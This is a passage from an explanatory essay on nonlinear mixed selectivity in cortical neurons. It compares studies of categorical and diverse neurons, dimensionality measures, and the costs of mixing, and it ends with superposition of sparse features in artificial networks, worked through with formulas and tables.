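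This result is narrower than the number 43 suggests. The test included only regions with at least 50 well-fitted neurons, and fewer than half of the regions appear in the plots of the results. Weak clusters are also hard to detect in a small sample. When the researchers pooled neurons from regions that had shown no clusters, clusters appeared in the somatomotor group, in the medial group and in the cortex as a whole. They attribute this to regions specialising in different things, though the larger samples must also have made the test more powerful. The pooled prefrontal regions still showed no clusters, which is perhaps the best evidence that their neurons really are diverse.

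Clustering does not imply pure selectivity either, because neurons can share a mixed profile. In the primary visual cortex, some clusters followed the block or whisker movement, but one responded to a combination of stimulus side, contrast and the mouse's choice. Neurons can also be diverse without any nonlinear mixing, if each adds up the same variables with different weights. The eight numbers came from a linear model, so they describe each variable's separate contribution and leave out interactions. The researchers repeated the test on average firing rates in 16 conditions, which include interactions, and found nearly the same decline along the hierarchy. But this still measures how much neurons differ from one another, so a population of additive neurons with varied weights could be classed as non-categorical.

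### The case for specialised cells

The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes a heated session on this question at a 2023 neuroscience conference. Supporters of specialisation cited cells in the visual cortex that fire when an object moves in a particular direction. They also cited a 2019 *Nature* paper, supported by a 2021 *eLife* study, on neurons in the rat prefrontal cortex that are tuned to confidence and reward and fire only when the animals make decisions. Liam Paninski, one of the senior researchers on the mouse study, replied that researchers who report such cells typically lower a single electrode into the brain and can miss quieter neighbours that respond to a range of stimuli.

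That objection applies less well to newer work. Salimian, Grier and Kaufman (2026), in *Neural activity profiles reveal overlapping, intermingled subpopulations spanning area borders in mouse*, imaged more than 39,000 neurons in five regions while mice reached for a drop of water at one of 15 positions. The method records every visible cell that expresses a fluorescent marker, so it doesn't favour the most active cells. They found several subpopulations with characteristic response profiles. Each spanned more than one region, and where subpopulations overlapped, their cells sat side by side.

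This need not contradict the findings of Posani and colleagues, because the two groups sorted neurons by different properties. Salimian and colleagues sorted them by the form of their responses, such as how long a response lasted and how sharply it distinguished between targets. Posani and colleagues' test on the wheel task compared which variables each neuron responded to and how strongly. Two neurons could both respond briefly and distinguish sharply between targets, and so belong to the same subpopulation, while preferring different targets.

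A group of neurons may also share a function without being limited to one kind of information. Life Science Network's *Flexible brain circuits can switch between different tasks* reports an experiment in which mice judged whether two tones were the same. A cluster of prefrontal neurons held the first tone in memory and, after the second tone, held the planned action instead. Neurons in the parietal cortex appeared to store only the tone. If we looked only at the first half of each trial, we would mislabel the prefrontal cells as neurons that store only tones.

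So specialised groups do exist, and the mouse study found some of its own. The account of nonlinear mixing can accommodate them as long as there are enough groups or enough variety within each. Posani and colleagues worked out how much variety is enough. For *k* clusters placed at random and *M* conditions, the greatest dimensionality they expect is

*M* × *k*(1 + σ²)² / [1 + *M* + *k*(1 + σ²)²],

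where σ measures how widely neurons scatter around the centre of their cluster. With 16 conditions and four perfectly tight clusters (σ = 0), this comes to about 3. If σ is 1, the same four clusters allow about 7.8. In the recordings, the formula's predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.72, and a fitted line had a slope close to 1.

### Why measures of dimensionality disagree

The dimensionality in that formula is not the number of independent directions that activity spans. It is the participation ratio, which takes account of how evenly the activity is spread over those directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the population's principal directions, then

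participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Three equal variances give a ratio of 3. Variances of 100, 1 and 1 give 102² / 10,002, or about 1.04, though the activity still extends in three directions.

The table compares four measures for four noiseless conditions. The count of independent directions includes the baseline, as before. The last column covers only the three ways of splitting the conditions into two pairs, because Posani and colleagues define separability using splits into equal groups.

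| Arrangement of the conditions | Independent directions | log₂ of possible labellings | Participation ratio | Equal splits a readout can make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points along a line | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Flat square | 3 | 3.8 | 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Regular tetrahedron | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Tetrahedron stretched tenfold in one direction | 4 | 4 | 1.04 | 3 of 3 |

The stretched tetrahedron has almost the same participation ratio as the line, but a readout can do as much with it as with the regular tetrahedron. Which measure matters more depends on noise, because a readout that relies on the short directions works only if the random variation between trials is small compared with them. In a real brain, that variation may be too large.

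The two measures disagree in this way in the mouse recordings. The participation ratio rose from sensory to cognitive regions, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Separability did not rise, because it was already about 90 percent or more in almost every region. Sensory regions therefore appear to have much simpler codes if judged only by the participation ratio, but appear as flexible as the other regions if judged only by separability.

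The separability figure is easy to overinterpret, however. Posani and colleagues first merged any conditions that a linear readout could not tell apart in a given region, which left between 5 and 16 conditions, generally more in cognitive regions. They then tried 200 random splits of these conditions and counted a split as possible if a readout was right on at least 65 percent of the trials not used to train it. Merging removes the distinctions that a readout is most likely to get wrong. High separability over 5 conditions also allows far fewer labellings than over 16, since 5 conditions have 32 possible labellings and 16 have 65,536. The 65 percent threshold is lenient too, because a readout that was right in only 11 of 16 equally common conditions would score 69 percent. We therefore can't compare these results with the 2.9 percent of labellings that additive neurons manage with four binary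 variables, which counts only labellings without a single error.

The paper's title changed between the first preprint and publication to emphasize separability. The first title called the neural code "always high-dimensional". The published title calls it "highly separable", according to Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*. That wording suits the results better, given how much the participation ratio varied. Posani's (2026) talk abstract from three months before publication, *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy*, also specifies that separability is maximal once we account for the information each region encodes. The data set seems to have grown from about 150 recording sessions in the first preprint to about 180 in the published paper, according to the essay *The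 Brain as a Network of Meaning*. The central findings, clusters in primary sensory regions and diverse neurons elsewhere, stayed the same.

A 2018 study of monkeys appears to contradict the trend in mice. The monkeys sorted stimuli by shape, colour and direction of motion, and the dimensionality of activity fell step by step from visual regions to the prefrontal cortex. Activity in visual regions followed the details of what was on the screen, while activity in the prefrontal cortex mostly reflected the current rule and the stimulus's category.

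The choice of conditions could account for much of this conflict. A visual region responds differently to two shades of the same colour category, but a prefrontal population that represents only the category responds to them almost identically. Conditions that differ mainly in sensory detail will therefore make visual regions look high-dimensional. The 16 conditions in the mouse study combined the side and contrast of the stimulus with whisker movement and the current block, and activity in prefrontal regions distinguished more of those combinations than activity in primary sensory regions did. The species and tasks differed too, so nobody can yet say how much of the disagreement would remain if both groups used the same conditions. Researchers also sometimes measure how activity changes over time within a single condition, and Posani and colleagues note that these changes are typically low-dimensional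 even in populations whose responses to different conditions span many dimensions.

Training also affects mixing. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports recordings of 376 neurons from two macaques, starting with their first session on the task. The monkeys saw a colour and then a shape, and the exclusive-or of the two predicted whether a reward would follow. Prefrontal dimensionality fell as they learned. They still needed some nonlinear mixing to compute the exclusive-or, but evidently not the full variety they began with. Most monkeys in recording experiments have practised one task for months, so their prefrontal dimensionality may be lower than when they first encountered it.

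## What does nonlinear mixing cost?

Nonlinear mixing separates conditions, which makes a readout flexible but also makes it harder to apply a rule learned in some conditions to others. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, list this as one of two drawbacks. The other is sensitivity to noise, because modest changes in firing rates can turn one pattern of activity into a very different one. This second drawback is less certain, since they add that mixing sometimes makes a code more robust to noise.

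### Why separated conditions generalise poorly

*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* illustrates the first cost with a triangle and a circle, each in red and in blue. We train a linear readout to tell triangles from circles using only the red stimuli, then test it on the blue ones. Its accuracy in this test is the cross-condition generalisation performance for shape.

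If the neurons are additive, the four stimuli form a flat square. The step from red circle to red triangle is the same as the step from blue circle to blue triangle, so a readout trained on red stimuli also works on blue ones. If each stimulus instead has its own grandmother cell, the readout learns a positive weight on the red-triangle cell and a negative weight on the red-circle cell. Neither cell responds to blue shapes, so the readout performs at chance on them.

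Most populations fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose activity varies along three directions. Shape shifts it by +1 or −1 along the first, and colour shifts it by +1 or −1 along the second. Along the third, activity rises by *h* for red triangles and blue circles and falls by *h* for red circles and blue triangles. A readout needs this third direction, the interaction, to compute the exclusive-or of shape and colour. The table gives the accuracy of well-trained readouts when each direction has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

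| Size of interaction, *h* | Exclusive-or | Shape, trained on red and tested on blue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 73% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 91% |
| 1 | 98% | 50% |

Generalisation falls slowly at first because the cosine of the angle between the circle-to-triangle step in red and the one in blue is (1 − *h*²)/(1 + *h*²). When the interaction *h* is small, *h*² is much smaller, so the cosine stays close to 1. The signal for exclusive-or, however, grows in proportion to *h*. A population can therefore gain a good deal of flexibility before it loses much generalisation.

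*Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* reports that high-frequency stimulation raised the dimensionality of cortical activity before a movement and lowered cross-condition generalisation. This shows that added dimensions can damage generalisation without any obvious benefit. It isn't evidence that the stimulation made the cortex more flexible, because the paper interprets the extra dimensions as a loss of structure.

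### How many inputs should each neuron respond to?

*The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off* (Barak, Rigotti and Fusi, 2013) studies this trade-off in a model with random connections. Two sources, such as a stimulus and a context, each produce random patterns of activity. A layer of neurons receives one pattern from each source through random weights, and each neuron fires if its total input exceeds a threshold. A linear readout learns to classify combinations of the two sources' patterns, and the researchers test it on noisy versions of those combinations.

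Generalisation has a narrower meaning here than in the test with red and blue shapes. The readout has already been trained on every combination and only has to classify noisy versions of them. Discrimination means responding differently to similar combinations, such as those that share a stimulus.

The threshold controls both abilities by setting the fraction of input patterns each neuron responds to. With a low threshold, a neuron responds to half of all patterns. With a high one, it responds only when many of its inputs happen to excite it at once, so a small change in the pattern is more likely to stop it responding. This sensitivity makes it easier to distinguish contexts but also makes the response more vulnerable to noise.

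We can calculate the effect for a large layer. The table covers two stimuli and two contexts, with noise that reverses 5 percent of the input cells. The second column gives the interaction's share of the variance between the four conditions, a share that can't exceed 33 percent in such a layer. The third gives the cosine of the angle between the step from the first stimulus to the second in one context and the same step in the other context. The last gives the correlation between the layer's responses to a clean input and to its noisy version.

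| Inputs each neuron responds to | Share due to interaction | Cosine between steps | Clean–noisy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold (additive) | 0% | 1 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 14% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 1% | 28% | 0.14 | 0.54 |

Reducing the fraction of active cells from 50 to 10 percent increases the interaction's share by two-fifths and lowers resistance to noise only slightly. Going from 10 to 1 percent brings a similar proportional gain but lowers noise resistance about twice as much. It also leaves only ten active cells in a layer of a thousand, so the readout depends heavily on each of them. Barak and colleagues found that the best fraction depends on the task but was close to 10 percent in all the realistic cases they analysed.

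Insects appear to use a similar compromise. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* reviews research on Kenyon cells, a layer of about 2,000 neurons that flies use to learn about odours. If only one Kenyon cell responded to each odour, the fly would miss an odour whenever that cell failed to respond. The fly would also have trouble treating similar chemical mixtures alike, because this is easier when the responses to them overlap. The review therefore suggests that sparse but not extremely sparse activity balances discrimination against generalisation.

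However, 10 percent shouldn't be taken as a target for every region. Prefrontal neurons in the 2013 picture-memory study responded across many conditions. But those conditions came from just two related tasks, so the same neurons may respond to a much smaller share of everything the monkeys encounter. Even so, the model's random patterns lack the regularities that make generalisation to new conditions possible.

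### Abstract geometry in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, looked for this kind of generalisation in monkeys. They call a variable abstract if a readout trained to decode it in some conditions also works in conditions left out of training. Walters (2020) describes the task in a commentary on the preprint. On each trial, two monkeys saw one of four images and had to keep holding a button or release it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a drink, and correct responses to the other two only moved the monkey on to the next trial. The experiment alternated between two contexts in which the correct responses and the rewards differed.

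To test whether context was abstract, the researchers might train a readout to distinguish the contexts using only rewarded images and then test it on unrewarded ones. They also calculated a parallelism score, which compares the directions that separate the contexts in the two sets of conditions, as the cosine does in the tables above. In the recordings, this score mostly rose and fell with generalisation.

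Before an image appeared, a readout could decode most of the variables, but few were abstract. Context and the previous trial's reward were abstract in the hippocampus and in both frontal regions recorded, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. The previous action was abstract only in the frontal regions. The geometry changed after the image appeared. The representation of context weakened in the frontal regions, and the representation of the coming action strengthened in the hippocampus.

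A code with perfectly additive geometry would have low separability, but Bernardi and colleagues found that a linear readout of the recorded populations could decode many variables besides context, reward and action. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into two equal groups in 35 ways. Context, reward and action account for three of these divisions, and most of the others are arbitrary groupings. The recorded populations therefore resemble the middle rows of the first table, where a modest interaction distorts the square but leaves its opposite sides roughly parallel.

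Walters points out that the images in one context appeared together in the same block of trials, so a readout might detect when a trial took place rather than which context was in force. Neural activity often drifts slowly, and this drift would generalise across images just as context does, so it could explain part of the result. Switching back and forth between the contexts reduces this problem, because a steady drift does not reverse each time the context changes. Drift also would not explain the results for reward and action, since both varied from trial to trial.

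The generalisation score can also mislead when a direction is preserved but reversed. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a readout trained to tell whether a player's own position in a game was on the left or right of the screen. It scored 0.73 on the position of the prey the player was chasing, but 0.32 on the position of the prey the player was not chasing. Chance is 0.5, so the readout was systematically wrong about the second prey. The code for that prey was well organised but along an inverted axis, so a downstream cell would have to reverse its weights to use it.

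### How learning makes a code more abstract

Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, recorded single neurons in patients with electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients learned which response to give to each image in two hidden contexts. When one association changed, they could infer that the others had changed too.

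Of the regions recorded, only the hippocampus represented several task variables at once in an abstract form. It did so only after patients had learned to make the inference, and the geometry was similar whether they learned by trial and error or from verbal instructions. The timing makes it more likely that the geometry is connected with reasoning and isn't just a response to the images. The researchers did not alter the geometry to see whether inference failed, so they could not tell whether the abstract code causes the ability to make the inference or only accompanies it.

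Prefrontal neurons in monkeys show a related change over a longer period. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* used two sets of colours, blue and green in one and pink and khaki in the other, to signal the same two contexts. Early in learning, a neuron's preference for one context in the first set did not significantly predict its preference in the second (*r* = −0.15). After learning, it did (*r* = 0.37), and a readout trained on one set could decode context in the other. The neurons had come to represent what the colours meant for the task as well as the colours themselves. Overall dimensionality fell over the same period, as we would expect from the trade-off.

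Training on many tasks that depend on the same variables may be enough to produce this structure. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* reports that artificial networks develop it without being instructed to. In the paper's example, a shopper judging the ripeness of an unfamiliar fruit benefits from a representation of firmness that works across many kinds of fruit. Training on a single task puts less pressure on a network to keep such a variable separate.

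### Does mixing make a code more or less reliable?

Studies of the second cost, sensitivity to noise, have produced results that seem to conflict. In *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, Orhan and Ma (2015) analysed neurons whose response to two objects is a weighted average of their responses to each object alone. Cortical neurons often behave roughly this way. Orhan and Ma measured the resulting loss of precision using Fisher information, which sets a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator, so no unbiased decoder could recover the lost precision.

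They found that averaging can make each stimulus much harder to recover. The loss was usually greater than that from even a large reduction in gain (the factor that scales a neuron's response), such as halving it. The loss also grew with the number of objects. They therefore suggest that attention helps mainly by reducing the influence of unattended objects, and only secondarily by strengthening responses or reducing noise.

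A simplified example with two groups of neurons shows why. The first group gives weight *w* to stimulus 1 and 1 − *w* to stimulus 2, and the second does the reverse. To estimate stimulus 1, a readout must subtract the contribution of stimulus 2, and this subtraction amplifies the noise. Compared with no mixing, the variance of the error is multiplied by

[*w*² + (1 − *w*)²] / (2*w* − 1)².

With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the variance of the error in estimating each stimulus rises 2.5 times. With equal weights, both groups carry the same average, and no readout can recover the two stimuli separately. If the noise variance is proportional to the firing rate, as it roughly is in many neurons, halving the gain only doubles the error variance.

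The weights in an average can't be negative, and this affects how much the readout loses. If one group weighted the stimuli by 0.71 and 0.71 and the other by −0.71 and 0.71, the two directions would be at right angles and the readout would lose nothing. When no weight is negative, the directions can be at right angles only if no neuron responds to both stimuli. Orhan and Ma also found that giving different neurons different mixtures reduces the harm but doesn't eliminate it.

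Averaging is linear mixing, and its drawback comes from overlapping directions. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, by Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, examines neurons that respond to specific combinations of features and concludes that nonlinear mixing, by contrast, helps make computation reliable.

In their model, a stimulus has *K* features with *n* possible values each. Each neuron responds to one combination of values for *O* of those features, and the population contains a neuron for every such combination. Selectivity is pure when *O* is 1, and the neurons are grandmother cells when *O* equals *K*. The population therefore has C(*K*, *O*) × *n*ᴼ neurons, of which C(*K*, *O*) are active at a time. Noise disturbs their responses, and a decoder chooses the most likely stimulus.

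Errors are most likely between the two stimuli whose activity patterns are closest. Johnston and colleagues measure energy as the sum of squared firing rates. At a fixed energy, the squared distance between the closest patterns is proportional to 2*O*/*K*, so more mixing always increases the distance. The table applies their formulas to three features with five values each, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.

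| Features combined by each neuron | Neurons | Active at once | Squared distance per unit of energy | Approximate error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 3 | 0.67 | 1 in 700 |
| 2 | 75 | 3 | 1.33 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 3 | 125 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 80 million |

The gain comes from greater dimensionality and does not require only a few neurons to be active. Rotating the activity patterns would spread each response over many neurons without changing the distances between the patterns.

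The two results are compatible because the models mix different things and hold different resources fixed. Orhan and Ma keep the same neurons but have them carry two signals, so a change in one stimulus changes their activity less distinctively than before. Johnston and colleagues add neurons for combinations of features while holding the energy used for spikes constant, so a change in one feature replaces a larger share of the active neurons. When they also counted the energy needed to maintain the extra neurons, mixed codes still did better over a wide range of energy budgets, although pure selectivity did better when energy was scarce.

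The two papers also measure error differently. Orhan and Ma ask how precisely a decoder can estimate a stimulus, whereas the error rates above measure how often the decoder picks the wrong one, no matter how close its answer is. In a fully mixed code every stimulus is equally far from every other, so the decoder can confuse a stimulus with a very different one. Confusing a line tilted at 90 degrees with one at 100 is much less serious than confusing it with one at 180. When Johnston and colleagues measured squared error, pure and partly mixed codes did better than the fully mixed code at low energy. Giving neurons wider response ranges reduced this problem, because neighbouring stimuli then activated some of the same cells.

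Where the noise enters also matters. Johnston and colleagues mostly add it after the mixing, when the patterns are already far apart. In the model by Barak and colleagues, the noise enters before the mixing, and a high threshold amplifies it along with the real differences between inputs. Johnston and colleagues also tested two kinds of input noise. All their codes did equally badly when the noise shifted a feature to a nearby value, but some of the more mixed codes did worse than the less mixed ones when it could shift a feature to any value.

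Their account predicts that the brain should mix features even when no behaviour requires reading out the combination. They tested this with recordings from the lateral intraparietal area, a region of the parietal cortex, in monkeys performing a task with two unrelated features. They found neurons that mixed the two. This fits the prediction, but random connections would also produce such neurons, whether or not the brain benefits from their reliability.

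### How much mixing should a brain use?

The number of neurons needed rises steeply with the number of features each neuron combines. With six features of ten values each, the formulas from Johnston and colleagues give 60 neurons for pure selectivity, 1,500 for neurons that combine two features, and a million for neurons that combine all six. Combining two features doubles the squared distance between the closest patterns compared with pure selectivity. Going from two features to six triples it again, but takes more than 600 times as many neurons.

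Partial mixing also preserves more generalisation than full mixing. In the population that combines pairs, five active neurons carry information about any one feature, each pairing it with a different partner. If one other feature changes, four of the five stay active, so a readout trained before the change should still work. In a population that combines all six features, a change in any of them silences the only active neuron. The pairwise population loses all five neurons only when all five other features change together.

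This favours moderate mixing in most circumstances, but the best amount depends on the task. Strong and varied mixing suits arbitrary rules that the animal can't anticipate, provided the inputs are fairly clean and neurons are plentiful. Nearly additive coding with weaker interactions is better for variables that keep their meaning across many situations, such as context or reward. The hippocampal and prefrontal recordings look more like this nearly additive coding, and the changes during learning suggest that a region can move towards it as a task becomes familiar.

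Johnston and colleagues also predict that neurons should combine fewer features where the brain must represent each one in fine detail, because the number of neurons required grows as *n*ᴼ. Cells in the primary visual cortex do seem to combine fewer features than prefrontal cells. But this difference may come from the experiments, because researchers rarely record both regions during the same task, and they usually choose finely graded stimuli for visual areas and broad categories for prefrontal ones.

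## How can a layer represent more features than it has neurons?

Nonlinear mixing uses extra neurons to make combinations of a few variables easy to read, whereas superposition saves neurons by sharing them among many sparse features.

The usual model is the sum of feature directions introduced earlier, which we can write more briefly as

*h* = *Wf*.

The list *f* holds the strengths of *n* features, *h* holds the activity of *m* neurons, and *W* is a table of weights with one column for each feature. Column *i*, written *wᵢ*, is the direction of feature *i*. Because there are more features than neurons, infinitely many lists *f* produce the same *h*, just as infinitely many pairs of numbers add up to 10. A decoder can find the right list only if it can rule out the others, and using the fact that most features are absent helps it do so. The neurons only add up contributions, so their selectivity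 for the features is pure or linear mixed, and any nonlinearity is in the decoder.

### Two features in one neuron

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share one neuron. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the neuron's activity is

*h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂.

The layer has no ReLU of its own, so this activity can be negative, unlike a firing rate. Feature 1 raises it and feature 2 lowers it, so the decoder reads feature 1 as ReLU(*h*) and feature 2 as ReLU(−*h*). In the table, each feature is independently active on 5 percent of inputs.

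| Features (*f*₁, *f*₂) | Share of inputs | *h* | ReLU readout of (*f*₁, *f*₂) | Best linear estimate of *f*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 90.25% | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.05 |
| (1, 0) | 4.75% | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.55 |
| (0, 1) | 4.75% | −1 | (0, 1) | −0.45 |
| (1, 1) | 0.25% | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.05 |

The ReLU readout makes a mistake only when both features are active. They then cancel out, and the neuron behaves as if neither were present. This happens on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of inputs.

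The ReLU readout explains about 95 percent of the variance in each feature, but the best linear estimate explains only half, however rare the features are, because the other feature contributes half of the variance in *h*. When feature 2 is active alone, the ReLU turns −1 into the correct 0, whereas the linear estimate of feature 1 drops to −0.45. For a yes-or-no answer about whether a feature is active, though, a linear readout with a threshold of 0.5 does as well as the ReLU. A poor linear estimate therefore doesn't show that a layer has failed to represent a feature.

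The alternative is to give the neuron to feature 1 alone and always guess the average, 0.05, for feature 2. The mean squared error, summed over both features, is then 0.0475, compared with 0.005 when the features share the neuron. With these two decoders, sharing has the lower error as long as each feature is active on less than a third of inputs.

### Five features in two neurons

With two neurons, we can draw the directions as arrows on a sheet of paper. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five sparse features in two neurons, and the five directions ended up pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the other pairs. If feature 1 is active alone at strength 1, reading along the five directions in turn gives

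1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31.

Only the first number should differ from zero, and the rest are interference. The ReLU removes the two negative numbers but leaves a false signal of 0.31 for each neighbour. A negative bias, which is a fixed amount subtracted from each number before the ReLU, can remove these too. Subtracting 0.31 leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the other four. Making every direction about a fifth longer and using a bias of −0.45 raises the 0.69 to 1.

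The bias also weakens real signals. With these settings, a feature active at strength 0.5 reads as 0.28, and a feature weaker than 0.31 reads as 0. Errors get worse when two features are active at once.

| Active features | Readings for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, the decoder misses both active features and reports one that is absent, because the arrows for features 1 and 3 add up to an arrow that points in the same direction as feature 2's and is 0.62 times as long. If features can vary in strength, no decoder can tell this pair from feature 2 alone.

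Such collisions are rare when features are sparse. If each of the five features is independently active on 5 percent of inputs, two or more are active together on 2.3 percent of inputs. This rises to 47 percent if each feature is active on 30 percent of inputs.

### When training produces superposition

Elhage and colleagues did not build the pentagon by hand. They generated artificial inputs in which each feature was 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compressed the features into *m* neurons and then reconstructed them as

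ReLU(*WᵀWf* + *b*),

where *Wᵀ* reads along each feature's own direction and *b* is the list of biases. Training adjusted *W* and *b* to reduce the squared error. Errors on some features counted more than errors on others, and the weight on a feature's error is its importance.

Without the ReLU, the network represented only the *m* most important features, however sparse they were. With the ReLU, the result for five features and two neurons depended on sparsity. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important features directions at right angles and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 percent of inputs, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, each pair working like the one-neuron example. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

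The error on an input with a single active feature explains the difference. If feature *i* is active at strength 1 and feature *j* has importance *Iⱼ*, the error is

*Iᵢ*(1 − ReLU(|*wᵢ*|² + *bᵢ*))² + Σ *Iⱼ* ReLU(*wᵢ*·*wⱼ* + *bⱼ*)²,

where |*wᵢ*| is the length of direction *i*, *wᵢ*·*wⱼ* is the overlap between two directions, and the sum runs over all the other features. The part before the plus sign is the penalty for under-reporting the active feature, and the sum is the penalty for interference. Without the ReLU, every overlap adds to the interference, and representing an extra feature never pays for the damage. With the ReLU, negative overlaps cost nothing, and a negative bias can make small positive overlaps free as well. But this formula describes inputs with only one active feature, which are a small minority when features are common.

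Less important features started sharing directions first. To study importance separately, the researchers trained networks with two features and one neuron, and varied one feature's importance from a tenth of the other's to ten times the other's. The networks ignored that feature, stored both features in opposite directions, or used the neuron for that feature alone, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes.

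We can use the earlier example with features of 0 or 1 to estimate when sharing begins. Suppose the less important feature has *I* times the importance of the other. Sharing then gives a smaller error than dropping the less important feature if each feature is active on less than *I*/(1 + 2*I*) of inputs. This threshold is 33 percent when the features are equally important, but only 8 percent when *I* is 0.1. It is lower when one feature is less important because sharing also causes errors on the more important one.

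A layer in superposition stores more features than it has neurons, but it may still leave some out. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls this partial representation, as distinct from full representation, in which the layer stores every feature.

### How features divide up a layer

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a layer each feature takes up. They define the capacity of feature *i* as

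*Cᵢ* = (*wᵢ*·*wᵢ*)² / Σ (*wᵢ*·*wⱼ*)²,

where the sum now includes feature *i* itself. A feature has a capacity of 1 if its direction is at right angles to all the others, and less if it overlaps with any of them. The capacity of a dropped feature is set at 0. In the one-neuron example, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1), or one half. In the pentagon, each has 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or about 0.4, and the five capacities add up to 2.

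The features' capacities can never add up to more than the number of neurons, so once a layer is full, one feature can gain capacity only if others lose it. Scherlis and colleagues treat training as dividing this fixed total, where capacity should go wherever it reduces the error most. If each increase in capacity helps a feature less than the last, several features may end up with a fraction of a dimension each. If each increase helps more than the last, the best division gives every feature either a whole dimension or nothing.

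In their own toy model, whose neurons square their inputs, sharing is worthwhile only if the features' kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a variable's variation comes from rare, large values, and a bell curve has a kurtosis of exactly 3. If a feature is usually 0 and otherwise equally likely to be 1 or −1, its kurtosis is 1 divided by the fraction of inputs on which it is active, so sharing is worthwhile only if that fraction is less than a third. A feature active on 5 percent of inputs has a kurtosis of 20. At that kurtosis, under the model's formulas, each feature above a certain importance gets its own dimension, features below about a tenth of that importance get none, and those in between share.

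Elhage and colleagues call this measure "dimensionality". In their networks, its values clustered at certain fractions, including 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proves that when features in this model use all the available capacity, they divide into groups that do not interfere with one another. Each group's directions are spread evenly over its own part of the space. Elhage and colleagues suspected that such regular shapes were partly a result of their choice of model. The model with squaring neurons supports that suspicion, because its features form one large, less regular group.

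### How much interference is unavoidable?

When features outnumber neurons, we can calculate the least interference that any arrangement must cause. Suppose we scale every linear readout so that it gives 1 when its own feature is active alone at strength 1. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) proves that the mean squared interference between two features is then at least

(*n* − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1)).

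For the pentagon, this limit is 3/8, which equals its actual interference. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, the square root of the limit is 0.030 with 10,000 features and 0.032 with a million. Adding features to a crowded layer therefore hardly changes how much each active feature interferes with the others.

The number of features active at once, *k*, matters much more. If the directions are random, an inactive feature's reading is a sum of *k* small positive and negative overlaps, and the typical size of that sum is √(*k*/*m*). The table applies this formula to 10,000 features with random directions in 1,000 neurons. Active features have strength 1, and a linear readout marks a feature as active when its reading exceeds 0.5.

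| Active features | Typical interference | False alarms per input |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 2 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 130 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 560 |

With 10 active features the readout is almost perfect. With 100, false alarms outnumber the real features by more than five to one.

### How wide must a layer be?

The width a layer needs depends on the decoder and on how reliable the decoder has to be. Mathematicians usually state these widths up to a constant factor, so "of order *k* log *n*" means some fixed multiple of *k* log *n*.

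Sparse optimisation allows the narrowest layers. It is a method from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder uses *W* to find the lists of feature strengths that would produce the observed activity, and selects the one with the smallest total absolute strength. With a suitable *W*, such as a typical random one, a width of order *k* log(*n*/*k*) is enough to recover exactly every list with at most *k* active features. This assumes that there is no noise, although related results limit the error when there is some. Two neurons are too few for the pentagon even with this decoder. When features 1 and 3 are each active at strength 1, their strengths total 2, but feature 2 alone produces the same activity at strength 0.62, so the decoder selects feature 2.

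Sparse optimisation involves a search, whereas a neuron in the next layer takes only one weighted sum. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, study the width needed when each feature must be read with a fixed weighted sum. They require every reading to be within a tolerance *ε* of the true value, for every combination of up to *k* active features with strengths between −1 and 1, again without noise. They prove that a width of order *k*² log *n* is enough and that, if *n* is greater than 5*k*³/*ε*², the width must be at least of order (*k*²/log *k*) log(*n*/*k*). The required width therefore grows almost with the square of the number of active features, whereas for sparse optimisation it grows roughly in proportion to that number.

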